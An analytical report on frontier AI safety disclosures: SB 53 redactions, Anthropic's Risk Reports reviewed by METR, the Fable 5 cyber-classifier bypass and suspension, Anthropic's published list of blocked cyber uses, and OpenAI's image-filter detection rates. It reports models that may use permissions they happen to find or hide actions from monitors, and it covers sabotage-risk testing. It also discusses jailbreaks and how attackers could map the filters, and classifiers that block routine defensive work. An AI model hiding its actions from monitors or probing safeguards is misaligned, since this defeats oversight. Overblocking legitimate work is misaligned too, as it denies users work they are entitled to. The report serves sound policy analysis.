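Nobody has to approve a redaction in advance. SB 53 doesn't require developers to send the unredacted documents to any authority, although the five-year rule keeps them available for a later investigation. California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents and, usually every three months, summaries of the risks from large developers' internal use of their models, but not the removed passages. Some federal testers examine models confidentially before release, but SB 53 gives them no role in reviewing redactions.

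Only the state's attorney general can sue, for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. An unnecessary redaction would arguably make a document non-compliant, but the attorney general would first need a reason to suspect one. Smaller frontier developers must follow the redaction rules too, but the penalties apply only to large ones. A retailer that suspects its supplier of citing "public safety" to redact poor results can complain, but it can't sue under this part of the law.

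Employees who have read the full text are better placed to notice an improper redaction. Staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents may report a suspected breach of the law to the attorney general, and the developer may not retaliate against them. They could therefore report a redaction they think hides something embarrassing. ZwillGen, a law firm, has warned companies that excessive redaction may undercut the value of their disclosures.

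### How much is safe to publish

The law's opening findings credit the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models with recommending "sound principles for policy". The group's California Report on Frontier AI Policy, published in June 2025, held that developers can safely publish general details of risk and that obscurity will not protect AI. The second point is close to Kerckhoffs's principle.

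The group's argument is convincing for levels 1 and 2, which give attackers little information they could not find by probing the model, but it is much weaker for level 3. Developers can make this distinction under SB 53, which lets them redact information to protect public safety.

A full account of why a model is safe may have to explain how the developer trained it, which could reveal trade secrets to rivals. The developer may also have promised confidentiality to a testing company, a data supplier or a large customer. SB 53 allows redactions to protect trade secrets or to comply with federal or state law, but it does not mention contracts. A private promise is not such a law, so the developer would have to show that the passage contained a trade secret or met another permitted ground. It could more easily leave the partner's information out of the document from the start, which would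 not require a redaction notice.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, is more permissive. Version 3.4, in force from 8 July 2026, lists reasons for redacting the company's Risk Reports.

| Ground for redaction | SB 53 | Anthropic's policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commercial | Trade secrets | Trade secrets, technical details and "other confidential business information" |
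| The developer's own security | Its cybersecurity | No separate ground |
| Public safety | Yes | Information that people could exploit to cause harm |
| Law and national security | US national security; federal and state law | Legal obligations, including national security rules and contracts with third parties |
| Personal privacy | Only where another ground applies | Yes |
| Other reasons | None | Possible, because the list is not exhaustive |

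Anthropic promises to disclose that each redaction exists, and aims to justify it briefly, though it warns that many justifications will be "very high-level".

The policy can be broader than the statute because SB 53's redaction clause covers only documents that a developer publishes to meet the law's publication duties. Anthropic states that it handles SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks, so the clause may not govern its Risk Reports. The law's ban on misleading statements is not limited to compliance documents. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz relays a complaint by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic's separate framework is weaker than its scaling policy and has no binding provisions on internal deployments.

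### Five redactions in a sabotage report

The most detailed public account of redactions in 2026 concerns a report that Anthropic wrote just before version 3 of its policy introduced Risk Reports. The report assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, might sabotage work in ways that later contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic said it had removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. Anthropic's technical staff and some reviewers from outside the company could read the removed text.

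One of those reviewers was METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that assesses the abilities and risks of AI models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) counts five redacted passages, four of which Anthropic had labelled "intellectual property protection" and one "public safety reasons". METR read all five and asked what kind of material they contained, whether the stated reasons were right, whether Anthropic had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements with the report.

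METR mostly supported the redactions. It judged that publishing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, though some information in one passage could have been public with little downside. One of the passages labelled as intellectual property contained none, although it was commercially sensitive. METR thought the safety redaction should have been labelled "public safety and operational security".

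These corrections to the labels would matter under SB 53. The law allows redactions to protect trade secrets, but not commercially sensitive information in general. Readers would also have learned from the fuller safety label that Anthropic was partly protecting its own operations, which is closer to the statute's separate ground of cybersecurity. Readers without the full text could not have found either problem.

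Some of what METR learned was in neither the public report nor the redacted passages. Anthropic told METR privately that a test of whether the model could carry out a hidden task unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model probably performed worse than reported. Anthropic also said that a scan for bad incentives in the model's training had failed on 4 per cent of the training environments, though a basic human review of these found nothing more worrying than in the rest. Such answers led METR to drop or downgrade several of its objections. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have included this information in the report, so its favourable verdict covers only the five redacted passages.

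### The February and August Risk Reports

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), the first under version 3, marks all of appendix 7.7 as redacted. METR reviewed the report's section on automated research and development, which covers the danger that AI could take over scientific work and speed it up faster than society can cope with. In *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR notes that Anthropic did not ask it to comment on any specific redactions, but that the section depends substantially on evidence the public could not see.

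Part of that evidence was a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. The report stated that none of them believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher. Five initially gave answers suggesting it might, and Anthropic followed up with them. Anthropic then told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR concluded that the report's statement was inaccurate. METR also pointed out that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, which did not necessarily mean a very low chance.

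METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests and the model's months of public use. It expected Anthropic to correct the sentence and wrote a second version of its review on that assumption, but it recommends reading the original. The episode shows the limits of a rule about redactions, because Anthropic had left out the fact that one person never answered rather than blacking it out. Only an outsider who could ask questions found the omission.

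Anthropic's report of 14 August 2026 disclosed a much larger failure. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a gap in the company's biological weapons filters lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. The gap affected platforms where about 50,000 vetted contractors rated the model's answers, the Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026). A setting meant only for staff had switched off the filters and the logging. Anthropic later searched the conversations, found 1,197 suspicious transcripts, and saw no clear malicious use.

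This is a level 3 disclosure, because it names the place where the safeguard failed, and Anthropic made it after finding the fault. An attacker can do little with it. It also gives deployers little help, since the gap was on the contractors' platforms and not in the service deployers buy. They do learn that a safeguard can be off for eleven months without the developer noticing. The February report did not cover those platforms as a source of risk, so even a reviewer with the full text would have found no redaction about them to question.

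Anthropic also had its model Claude Mythos 5 review the August report, with access to internal documents. According to iXBT, the model wrote that the report was mostly candid, but that one section was more reassuring than the full record allowed and that Anthropic had left out the most informative incident. Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it. Anthropic's own model is hardly an independent auditor, but its criticism was specific and concerned an omission that no redaction notice would have revealed.

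Other gaps in the August report are closer to ordinary redactions. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* (2026), from the Japanese trade press, notes that Anthropic withheld some details of cybersecurity-related findings. The published text still warns that models may use permissions they happen to find, or make their actions harder for monitoring systems to see. A company that lets such a model work on its computers can restrict the model's permissions without knowing how it hid its actions.

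### When an outsider must see the full text

Anthropic's policy requires outside review only if a Risk Report covers "highly capable" models and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that automation has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. A report is significantly redacted if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. The decision on redactions belongs to Anthropic's chief executive, its Responsible Scaling Officer, its board, or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a company governance body. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls the capability condition a very high bar.

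Under these conditions, Anthropic could redact most of what it writes about its biological weapons filters without triggering a compulsory review, as long as its models stayed below the threshold for automated research. The Trust can request a review at any time, but it had not requested one for the August report when Zvi Mowshowitz wrote *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). He thought it should at least request one for the next report. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted version and can raise concerns, which is a real check, but customers can't observe it.

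When a review is compulsory, the reviewer has no financial interest in Anthropic and sees everything except what the company must withhold for legal reasons. The reviewer publishes a verdict on the redactions, using the same four tests that METR applied to the sabotage report. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days.

METR has reviewed parts of both Risk Reports, though nothing indicates that these conditions required it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers one section of the August report and was published on 20 October, almost ten weeks after that report. The reviewers worked only from the internal version and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's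 Risk Report* (2026) followed on 5 November and was based on a private version and extensive other data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

For that second review, Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted text. This gives readers an outsider's statement of how much the redactions matter, which SB 53 does not. But METR's reviews focus on misalignment and automated research. METR did not examine the February report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons, where the filters matter most, and it acknowledges that it lacks expertise in those weapons.

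Anthropic redacted much more of a companion report by METR on the speed of Anthropic's research. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the co-founder Sam McCandlish says "We redacted a lot" and accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. He says the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR had described. Swire treated security and competition as largely separate reasons for secrecy, but here the same redactions serve both.

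### OpenAI, New York and Illinois

For OpenAI, the closest comparison is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, none of the four companies had further redacted information important to its conclusions. That is reassuring about the report itself, but the report does not assess redactions in OpenAI's documents one by one, as METR did for Opus 4.6.

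New York's legislature dealt more directly with how to check redactions. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, allowed "appropriate redactions" in a developer's published safety protocol, but let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division see the protocol on request with only the redactions that federal law required. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, and the amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. In Illinois, SB 315 provides for independent audits. An auditor with the full text could judge whether a redaction was necessary and might also notice what the developer had never written down. Deployers would benefit only if the auditor could publish that judgement.

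## Anthropic's published list of what Claude Fable 5 blocks

In early July 2026, Anthropic published a detailed list of the cybersecurity requests that Claude Fable 5 should block. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 explicitly requires such a list. Anthropic had released the model on 9 June. Within three days, researchers at Amazon had found a way round its safeguards, the US government had restricted who could use it, and Anthropic had switched it off for everyone. The list appeared just after service resumed.

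### Nineteen days offline

Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and nearly all human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected cyber defenders, in a programme called Project Glasswing, and released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers to screen its use. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. At launch, Anthropic said the classifiers covered three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (extracting a model's abilities to train a competing one).

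Anthropic also released test results, which are level 2 facts. According to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*, an automated attacker succeeded at 5.4 per cent of mostly simple offensive tasks on Fable 5, compared with 56.6 per cent on Opus 4.8. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, got past the safeguards on single requests within a few hours but did not complete a long attack. Customers therefore knew from the start that the filters were strong but not perfect.

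Most of what the public knows about the government's reasons for acting comes from the press. Hindustan Times' *The Hacker Sent by Anthropic to Calm the Government’s Nerves* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called officials including the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, to tell them what his researchers had found. On 12 June officials told Anthropic to take its newest models down that day or face a ban on foreign users. A source close to the company said the officials gave it 90 minutes and no details of the security risk. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, then sent a letter imposing export controls.

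The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for every user. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that a narrow bypass was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Deployers that had built on Fable 5 lost access the same day and had no way to judge how serious the problem was.

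Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of the Amazon report. The researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight it tried could produce the same demonstration. It concluded that the bypass had unlocked only routine defensive work, which the filters had been blocking out of caution.

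Anthropic is an interested party. It wanted its product back, and it chose the comparison models and ran the tests. But independent security researchers who analysed the report came to a similar view, according to Hindustan Times. They found that Amazon had not fully jailbroken the model or used it to write the code needed for a cyberattack. Officials were more worried, because the model had revealed vulnerabilities that they thought it should have withheld. Some also wanted Anthropic to admit that it could have handled the release and its communication with the White House better.

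The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July. By then the company had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and, according to Anthropic, government testers had called the safeguards extraordinarily strong. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

### Four categories of cyber use

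Anthropic published the list with a draft scale for grading jailbreaks. The list sorts security work into four categories. "Dual use" means the same activity can serve attackers and defenders.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited use | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water systems; writing malware | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (breaking into a system, with permission, to test it); writing exploits; finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss | Block everything until Anthropic can restrict access to known good actors |
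| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find; testing cryptographic protocols for research | Allow many requests but still block "a large fraction" |
| Benign use | Fixing known flaws in code; analysing logs; taking malware apart to see how it works | Allow everything, so that any block is probably a mistake |

Anthropic distinguishes the first two categories by whether attackers or defenders benefit more. Defenders have some use for prohibited activities, such as testing whether data can leave a network unnoticed, but attackers have far more. High-risk activities are everyday work for security professionals. Whether a penetration test is legitimate or criminal depends on who is doing it and whether the system's owner agreed, and a classifier can't reliably determine either from the text of a request. Anthropic therefore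 blocks the whole high-risk category and offers vetted professionals a separate route to access.

The line for finding vulnerabilities is harder to apply because it depends on what other companies' models can do. If only Fable 5 could find a flaw in July, three other models might be able to find it by October, and the same request would then belong in a lower category. Neither a deployer nor an attacker can tell from the list where that line is on a given day.

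Anthropic also names some topics that these classifiers don't cover, including fraud without malware, cheating in games, and bypassing CAPTCHAs. It says that separate classifiers block some of these and that it doesn't consider others harmful, but it doesn't say which are which. A bank that builds on Fable 5 at least learns that it should ask about fraud. Anthropic adds that it doesn't try to stop users from getting Claude to reveal its system prompt, so a retailer that has put an unannounced discount code in its chatbot's system prompt should move it.

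The list also complicates Anthropic's defence over the Amazon report. The company had said the bypass reached only low-risk work, but the list puts exploit development in the high-risk category and makes no exception for exploits that other models could write. By the list's categories, the safeguards seem to have missed something they should have blocked, although one piece of demonstration code that eight other models could reproduce is a weak reason to withdraw a product worldwide. If Anthropic had published the categories on 9 June, officials and the company could at least have argued about which one the finding belonged in.

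### How the safety margin works

Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that it believes are probably harmless, which it calls the "safety margin". A request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

Widening the margin means lowering the classifier's threshold. Suppose, with invented figures, that users send 10,000 security requests and Anthropic wants to stop 1,000 of them. With a narrow margin, the classifier blocks 900 of those 1,000 and 450 of the 9,000 harmless requests. With a wide margin, it blocks 980 of the requests Anthropic wants to stop and 2,700 of the harmless ones.

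| | Narrow margin | Wide margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests missed | 100 | 20 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 450 | 2,700 |
| Recall | 90% | 98% |
| Precision | 67% | 27% |

The wide margin stops 80 more harmful requests and 2,250 more harmless ones, or about 28 false alarms for each extra catch. This is worthwhile if a miss does more than 28 times as much damage as a false alarm. Most people would accept that ratio when a miss could mean expert help with an attack on a hospital, but it is much less attractive if any other model would answer most of the 80 requests. The fallback to Opus 4.8 reduces the damage from a false alarm, because the user gets a somewhat weaker answer instead of none. Widening the margin further would probably cause more false alarms per catch, since the last 20 harmful requests are likely to look the most like ordinary work.

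The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. If a trick makes requests look slightly more innocent than they are, the first blocked requests to get through are those just inside the boundary, and with a wide margin those are mostly harmless. Anthropic classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June as minor in this sense. The margin gives less protection against a technique that disguises a request completely, and Anthropic expects people to find some harmful jailbreaks.

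Anthropic described the margin and so told customers about one kind of classifier error, which is an unusual level 3 disclosure. A list of the harmless inputs that a filter blocks is of almost no use to attackers, unlike a list of the harmful inputs that it misses. Developers can therefore be far more open about false alarms than about misses.

Anthropic could have disclosed more. It did not publish how often the classifiers block requests in each of the four categories, or how much larger the margin is than before. A false alarm rate for log analysis would have helped every security company that uses the model, at little risk. Anthropic had better reasons to withhold other details, including the thresholds, the classifiers' training examples and the kinds of harmful input they tend to miss. It had already described the design in Fable 5's system card. According to SC Media, the card describes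 a first stage that screens the model's internal activity for signs of misuse and a second classifier that makes the final decision on anything flagged. Publishing the design while keeping the settings secret is close to what Sidhpurwala and colleagues recommend.

### Blocked defenders

Security professionals began complaining within days of the launch. Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive research at IBM's X-Force security team, wrote that Fable 5 rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, found that asking it to write secure code set off the safeguards. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told CSO that the classifiers had rerouted his routine incident response, detection and basic forensic work.

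All of this should count as benign under the July list. These are individual reports, not measurements, and they predate both the list and the new classifier. But the new classifier increased false alarms in coding, so there is no reason to think the problem went away in July.

Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in under 5 per cent of sessions on average. That figure covers all users and all the classifiers, so it is a poor guide to how often security work is interrupted. If 3 per cent of sessions concerned security and the classifiers interrupted all of them, the overall figure could still be below 5 per cent, but a company that does only security work would be interrupted in every session.

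Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* gives a second reason for frequent blocks. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, as well as what the user types. That may explain Palmiotti's blog post, and it is a particular nuisance for defenders, whose files contain a lot of attackers' code. It also makes long jobs likely to be interrupted. If each step of an automated investigation has a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm, and the steps are independent, an investigation of 50 steps has a 64 per cent chance of at least one.

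Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, argues that such delays favour attackers, who can use models with few restrictions. He works for Talos, the security research group at Cisco, which sells security products. His main example is from July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to do the forensic work, and the company lost time switching to GLM-5.2, a model it could run itself. Bianco doesn't name the model that refused, so the case is evidence about cloud models in general and not about Fable 5. He advises security teams to record how often their models refuse and to have a replacement ready. Anthropic did not publish a false alarm rate, but a deployer that keeps such records can work out the rate for its own work.

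Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

### Planning a security product

Suppose a security firm wants to build a service on Fable 5 that sorts alerts, scans customers' source code for flaws and runs penetration tests. The July list lets the firm predict much of what will work before it writes any software. Sorting alerts is benign and should usually work. Scanning code is partly low-risk, so many requests will fail, and requests to find deeper flaws are more likely to be blocked. Penetration testing won't work at all.

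The firm then has to handle blocked requests. Anthropic's own apps automatically switch them to Opus by default, but customers who connect their software directly to the model must set up this switch themselves. Until they do, a blocked request returns an ordinary success code and the reason the model stopped. Software that checks only for error codes could record an unfinished scan as clean, which is worse in a security product than a visible failure.

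Falling back to Opus 4.8 doesn't help with every blocked request, because Opus also has filters for prohibited and high-risk use, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*. If Fable 5 hands a penetration test to Opus 4.8, Opus may well block it too. The fallback is most useful for low-risk and benign work that Fable 5 has blocked by mistake or within its margin.

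For high-risk work, the firm needs permission through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which relaxes the cyber safeguards for security professionals after checking their identity and work. Before October 2026 the program covered only Opus and Sonnet models, so a firm that Fable 5 had blocked could get fewer restrictions only on a less capable model. On 6 October Anthropic announced three tiers that include Claude Mythos 5.1, Fable's less restricted counterpart.

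| Tier | Work it allows | Who can have it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Organisations, up to 75 users |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users, after a review with the US government |

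All three tiers still exclude extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose.

Approval covers only the firm's own systems unless the firm applies separately to serve clients. It can do so if its own staff run the model and send customers a finished report. In October, Anthropic was not yet accepting applications for products that customers operate themselves. By early December, it accepted them for defensive products whose users can neither instruct the model nor see its raw output. Products that let customers prompt the model remained ineligible, which seriously limits the value of special access for deployers. Anthropic can vet the firm, but it has no comparable way to vet everyone who might buy the firm's product.

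Some deployers already tell their own customers about the safeguards. In documentation reproduced on Tech Dev Notes (2026), the maker of the coding tool Cursor warns business customers that Anthropic's safeguards on Opus models can limit legitimate security work, and directs them to the verification programme. These customers can then plan for refusals.

### What an attacker could work out anyway

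The four categories contain 35 entries. An attacker who tried 20 requests for each would have a rough copy of the list after 700 requests. The notices make this easier, because each one shows that a classifier has intervened.

Anthropic makes probing more expensive in biology, distillation and the development of advanced language models by charging for requests that it blocks before the model answers. These are the areas where it has the fewest false alarms. It does not charge for cyber requests blocked at that stage. The cyber classifier's wide safety margin means it also blocks legitimate requests from defenders, and charging would bill them for its mistakes. Without a charge, however, attackers can also test the filter without paying for blocked requests. They still risk discovery, since Anthropic introduced 30-day retention of Fable 5 traffic partly to detect new jailbreaks.

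Trial and error can't reveal why a request failed. Two refusals look the same to an attacker even if one protects against ransomware and the other is a mistake that Anthropic would like to correct. The list distinguishes these cases, which is more useful to a deployer than to an attacker. A deployer can expect blocks in the margin to become rarer and blocks on ransomware to stay, and plan its product accordingly. An attacker mostly learns that Anthropic wants to block malware, which the attacker would already expect.

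The list does help attackers in a few ways. It would save a methodical attacker some of those 700 requests. Its benign category shows what Anthropic regards as innocent work, though not how well a classifier can distinguish that work from malicious requests disguised as it. The topics outside the cyber classifiers' scope are probably the most useful to a criminal, because protection might be weaker there. Anthropic limited that benefit by not revealing which of those topics other classifiers cover.

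Anthropic had already tried hiding one safeguard. At launch, Fable 5 restricted some requests about developing advanced language models without telling the user. In a statement on X, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company said that "visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". It said an invisible safeguard could be narrower, with very few false positives, and ready sooner.

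This safeguard was hidden like Swire's camera, but it interfered with paying customers' work rather than only watching, and a deployer could not have known when it did. After complaints, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff", apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. It also warned that false positives might increase while it refined the classifiers. Telling deployers when a filter acts can therefore make the filter less accurate, because one that attackers can see has to block a wider range of requests.

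### Changes since July

The categories changed on 1 September, as Anthropic had warned they would, when it released Fable 5.1. Customers may use the new model to find software vulnerabilities but not to write exploits for them. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the safeguards still send requests for penetration testing, exploit generation and scanning compiled programs to Opus models. Users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, could expect about 60 per cent fewer cyber interventions per session than with the previous safeguards on Fable 5.

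Anthropic attributes part of that drop to the new permission to look for vulnerabilities, so some requests get through because the rule changed, not because the classifier became more accurate. The company gave no starting rate, so a customer can't work out how many interventions remain. It still tells users, on a help page that covers both versions, to expect "high fallback rates" for routine cybersecurity tasks.

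The announcement describes the changes without restating the four categories. It does not explain whether Fable 5.1 may look for flaws that other models would miss, which Anthropic classed as high-risk in July. The treatment of malware is also unclear. The July list classed taking malware apart as benign, but an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page warned that the classifiers on its generally available models might interrupt malware analysis. Both statements can be true if the list describes what Anthropic intends and the page describes what happens in practice. A firm planning a malware-analysis service should rely on the October page.

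A deployer that reads only the July list could now wrongly leave code scanning out of its product or wrongly promise uninterrupted malware analysis. The AI Act's duty to keep documentation up to date would help if it clearly applied to filters. A dated list for each model would serve deployers better than several announcements and help pages, and would give attackers little that those pages don't already contain.

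Claude Opus 5, released in July, also hands flagged cyber requests to Opus 4.8, but less often than Fable 5 did, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. A less capable model with fewer interruptions may be the better purchase for some security work. Buyers could extend this comparison to other suppliers only if OpenAI and Google sorted requests into similar categories. Anthropic is drafting its jailbreak scale with Google and other companies, but the scale grades bypasses and does not define what a filter should block.

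## OpenAI's published detection rates for image safeguards

Anthropic's July list for customers describes what Fable 5's cyber classifiers should block but gives no success rate for any category. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), published in April for its image generator, describes forbidden images only in broad terms, such as violence and sexual content, but reports how many of them each filter caught. OpenAI published a second card in September for the next version of the generator, and a third in November for a classifier that other companies can use to find images of child sexual abuse on their own platforms.

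### Two filters tested on the same images

ChatGPT Images 2.0 makes pictures from written requests and edits pictures that users upload. A prompt filter checks each request before the image model receives it. An image filter, an AI model trained to reason about OpenAI's content policies, checks the image model's input and then the finished picture.

To test its image safeguards, OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden images and used them to generate 3,112 pictures. An automated grader judged the pictures, and OpenAI used the consensus of ten judgements for each one. It then worked out which of the violating pictures each filter would have caught on its own. OpenAI repeated the test in "thinking mode", in which the system reasons and can search the web before it generates an image.

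| Measure | Definition | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Images generated | All pictures from the test prompts | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images | Pictures that broke policy, according to the grader | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Image filter | Violating images it catches | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Prompt filter | Violating images it catches | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
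| Prompt filter only | Violating images that it catches and the image filter misses | 60 (8.8%) | 49 (10.6%) |
| Combined | Violating images that at least one filter catches | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Undetected | Violating images that both filters miss | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Safe output | Share of all images that were harmless or that a filter caught | 3,085 (99.1%) | 6,886 (99.2%) |

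In standard mode, the image filter caught 598 of the 685 violating images and the prompt filter caught another 60, for a combined 658, or 96.1 per cent. Adding the two filters' totals would give 1,127, because it would count twice the 469 images that both filters caught.

The retailer with two filters in a row lacked this information about overlap. The image filter missed 87 images, and the prompt filter missed 27 of those, or 31 per cent. Across all 685 images, the prompt filter missed 23 per cent. If the two filters had failed independently, about 20 images would have got past both. The filters therefore tend to fail on the same images, although one checks text and the other checks pictures. How strong that tendency is remains uncertain, because the sample has only 87 images.

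The prompt filter is well worth having, since without it 87 violating images would have got through instead of 27. Multiplying two suppliers' miss rates will probably underestimate the combined miss rate, and a deployer's own filter may well have trouble catching the same 27 images if it checks the same prompts or images. Using other evidence, such as an account's history, might work better. The card has no separate figures for companies that connect their own software to the model through OpenAI's API, so a deployer should also ask whether both filters run on its requests.

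In thinking mode the filters' failures were almost independent, but each filter was much weaker, and one violating image in eight escaped both. Yet the share of safe output was almost the same as in standard mode. OpenAI explains that it trained the thinking model to turn a harmful request into a harmless picture, so far fewer violating images reached the filters. The ones that did may have been harder to recognise, as happened with the fake news articles that got past Grover's detector. A buyer who saw only the combined recall would conclude that thinking mode was more dangerous, while the share of safe output alone would not show how much depended on the model's training.

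The thinking-mode figures also rest on fewer distinct prompts than they appear to. The first run produced so few violating images that OpenAI ran the same prompts again, so a few prompts could account for many of the 464. In both modes, recall is measured against the grader's verdict, so a harmful image that the grader missed counts as safe.

OpenAI did not report precision for these filters. The grader passed 2,427 of the standard-mode pictures, but OpenAI did not report how many of them the filters would have blocked. A publisher of medical textbooks would want to know that number before building on the model. For dangerous biological images, OpenAI tested its monitor on 772 pictures but reported only that recall and precision were "comparable" to those of its text filters.

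Attackers gain very little from the April figures. They cannot choose which filter they face, and they cannot work out from a 96 per cent detection rate which prompts make up the undetected 4 per cent.

### What changed in September

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) covers two new models, Sunburst and Flare. It sorts the test prompts by final outcome and breaks the results down by type of harm. It no longer gives separate rates for each filter, so readers can't calculate the overlap. The table gives the overall results and three of the nine categories.

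| Prompts | Model | Safe image generated | Unsafe image blocked | Unsafe image shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |
| All | Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| All | Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
| Sexual | Sunburst | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Extremism | Sunburst | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | Sunburst | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |

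Reporting rates by category is the main improvement for deployers, because a single overall rate would have hidden differences in risk. Sunburst rarely produced a safe picture from a sexual prompt, but the filters stopped nearly all of the unsafe ones. For prompts about wrongdoing, it usually produced a safe picture, but about 22 per cent of the unsafe ones reached the user. A company that uses the model to make party invitations can see that it faces different risks from one that uses it to illustrate crime stories.

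Some of these percentages are based on very few pictures. The extremism results are consistent with a set of only 39 prompts, on which Images 2.0 failed once and Sunburst never failed. With no failures in 39 prompts, the true failure rate could still be up to about 8 per cent. The wrongdoing results are consistent with 245 prompts, with seven failures for the newer model and six for the older one. OpenAI compared the models prompt by prompt with a standard statistical test and found no significant difference in how often they showed an unsafe image, overall or in any category, so the fall from 1.64 to 1.09 per cent could be due to chance.

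A deployer should not compare the September figures with April's either. In April, 27 of 3,112 images (0.87 per cent) from Images 2.0 got through in standard mode. In September the same product, now the baseline, had a rate almost twice as high. OpenAI does not explain the difference. The prompts, the grader or the filters may have changed, and OpenAI warns that the results apply only to one fixed set of prompts and the configurations it tested. If each card measures safeguards differently, customers can compare models within a card but cannot track a safeguard over time.

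OpenAI also gives no reason for dropping the separate figures for each filter. It had added a check that considers uploaded pictures and prompts together, so splitting the figures between two filters may no longer have made sense. Concern about helping attackers is a weak explanation, because the April figures gave them very little they could use.

The new breakdown is closer to level 3, but it is fairly safe to publish. People who want a violent picture have already chosen the harm, so they do not benefit from learning that the filters are weaker on something else. They can still choose the language, format or wording, so recall figures for each of those would help them far more. The September card has no such figures.

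### Finding new images of child abuse

OpenAI's (2026) model card, published on 16 November, covers a classifier for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Companies already find known material with hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of each upload with fingerprints of images that investigators have verified. A new image has no fingerprint on file, so finding it requires a classifier that estimates from the image itself whether it shows abuse.

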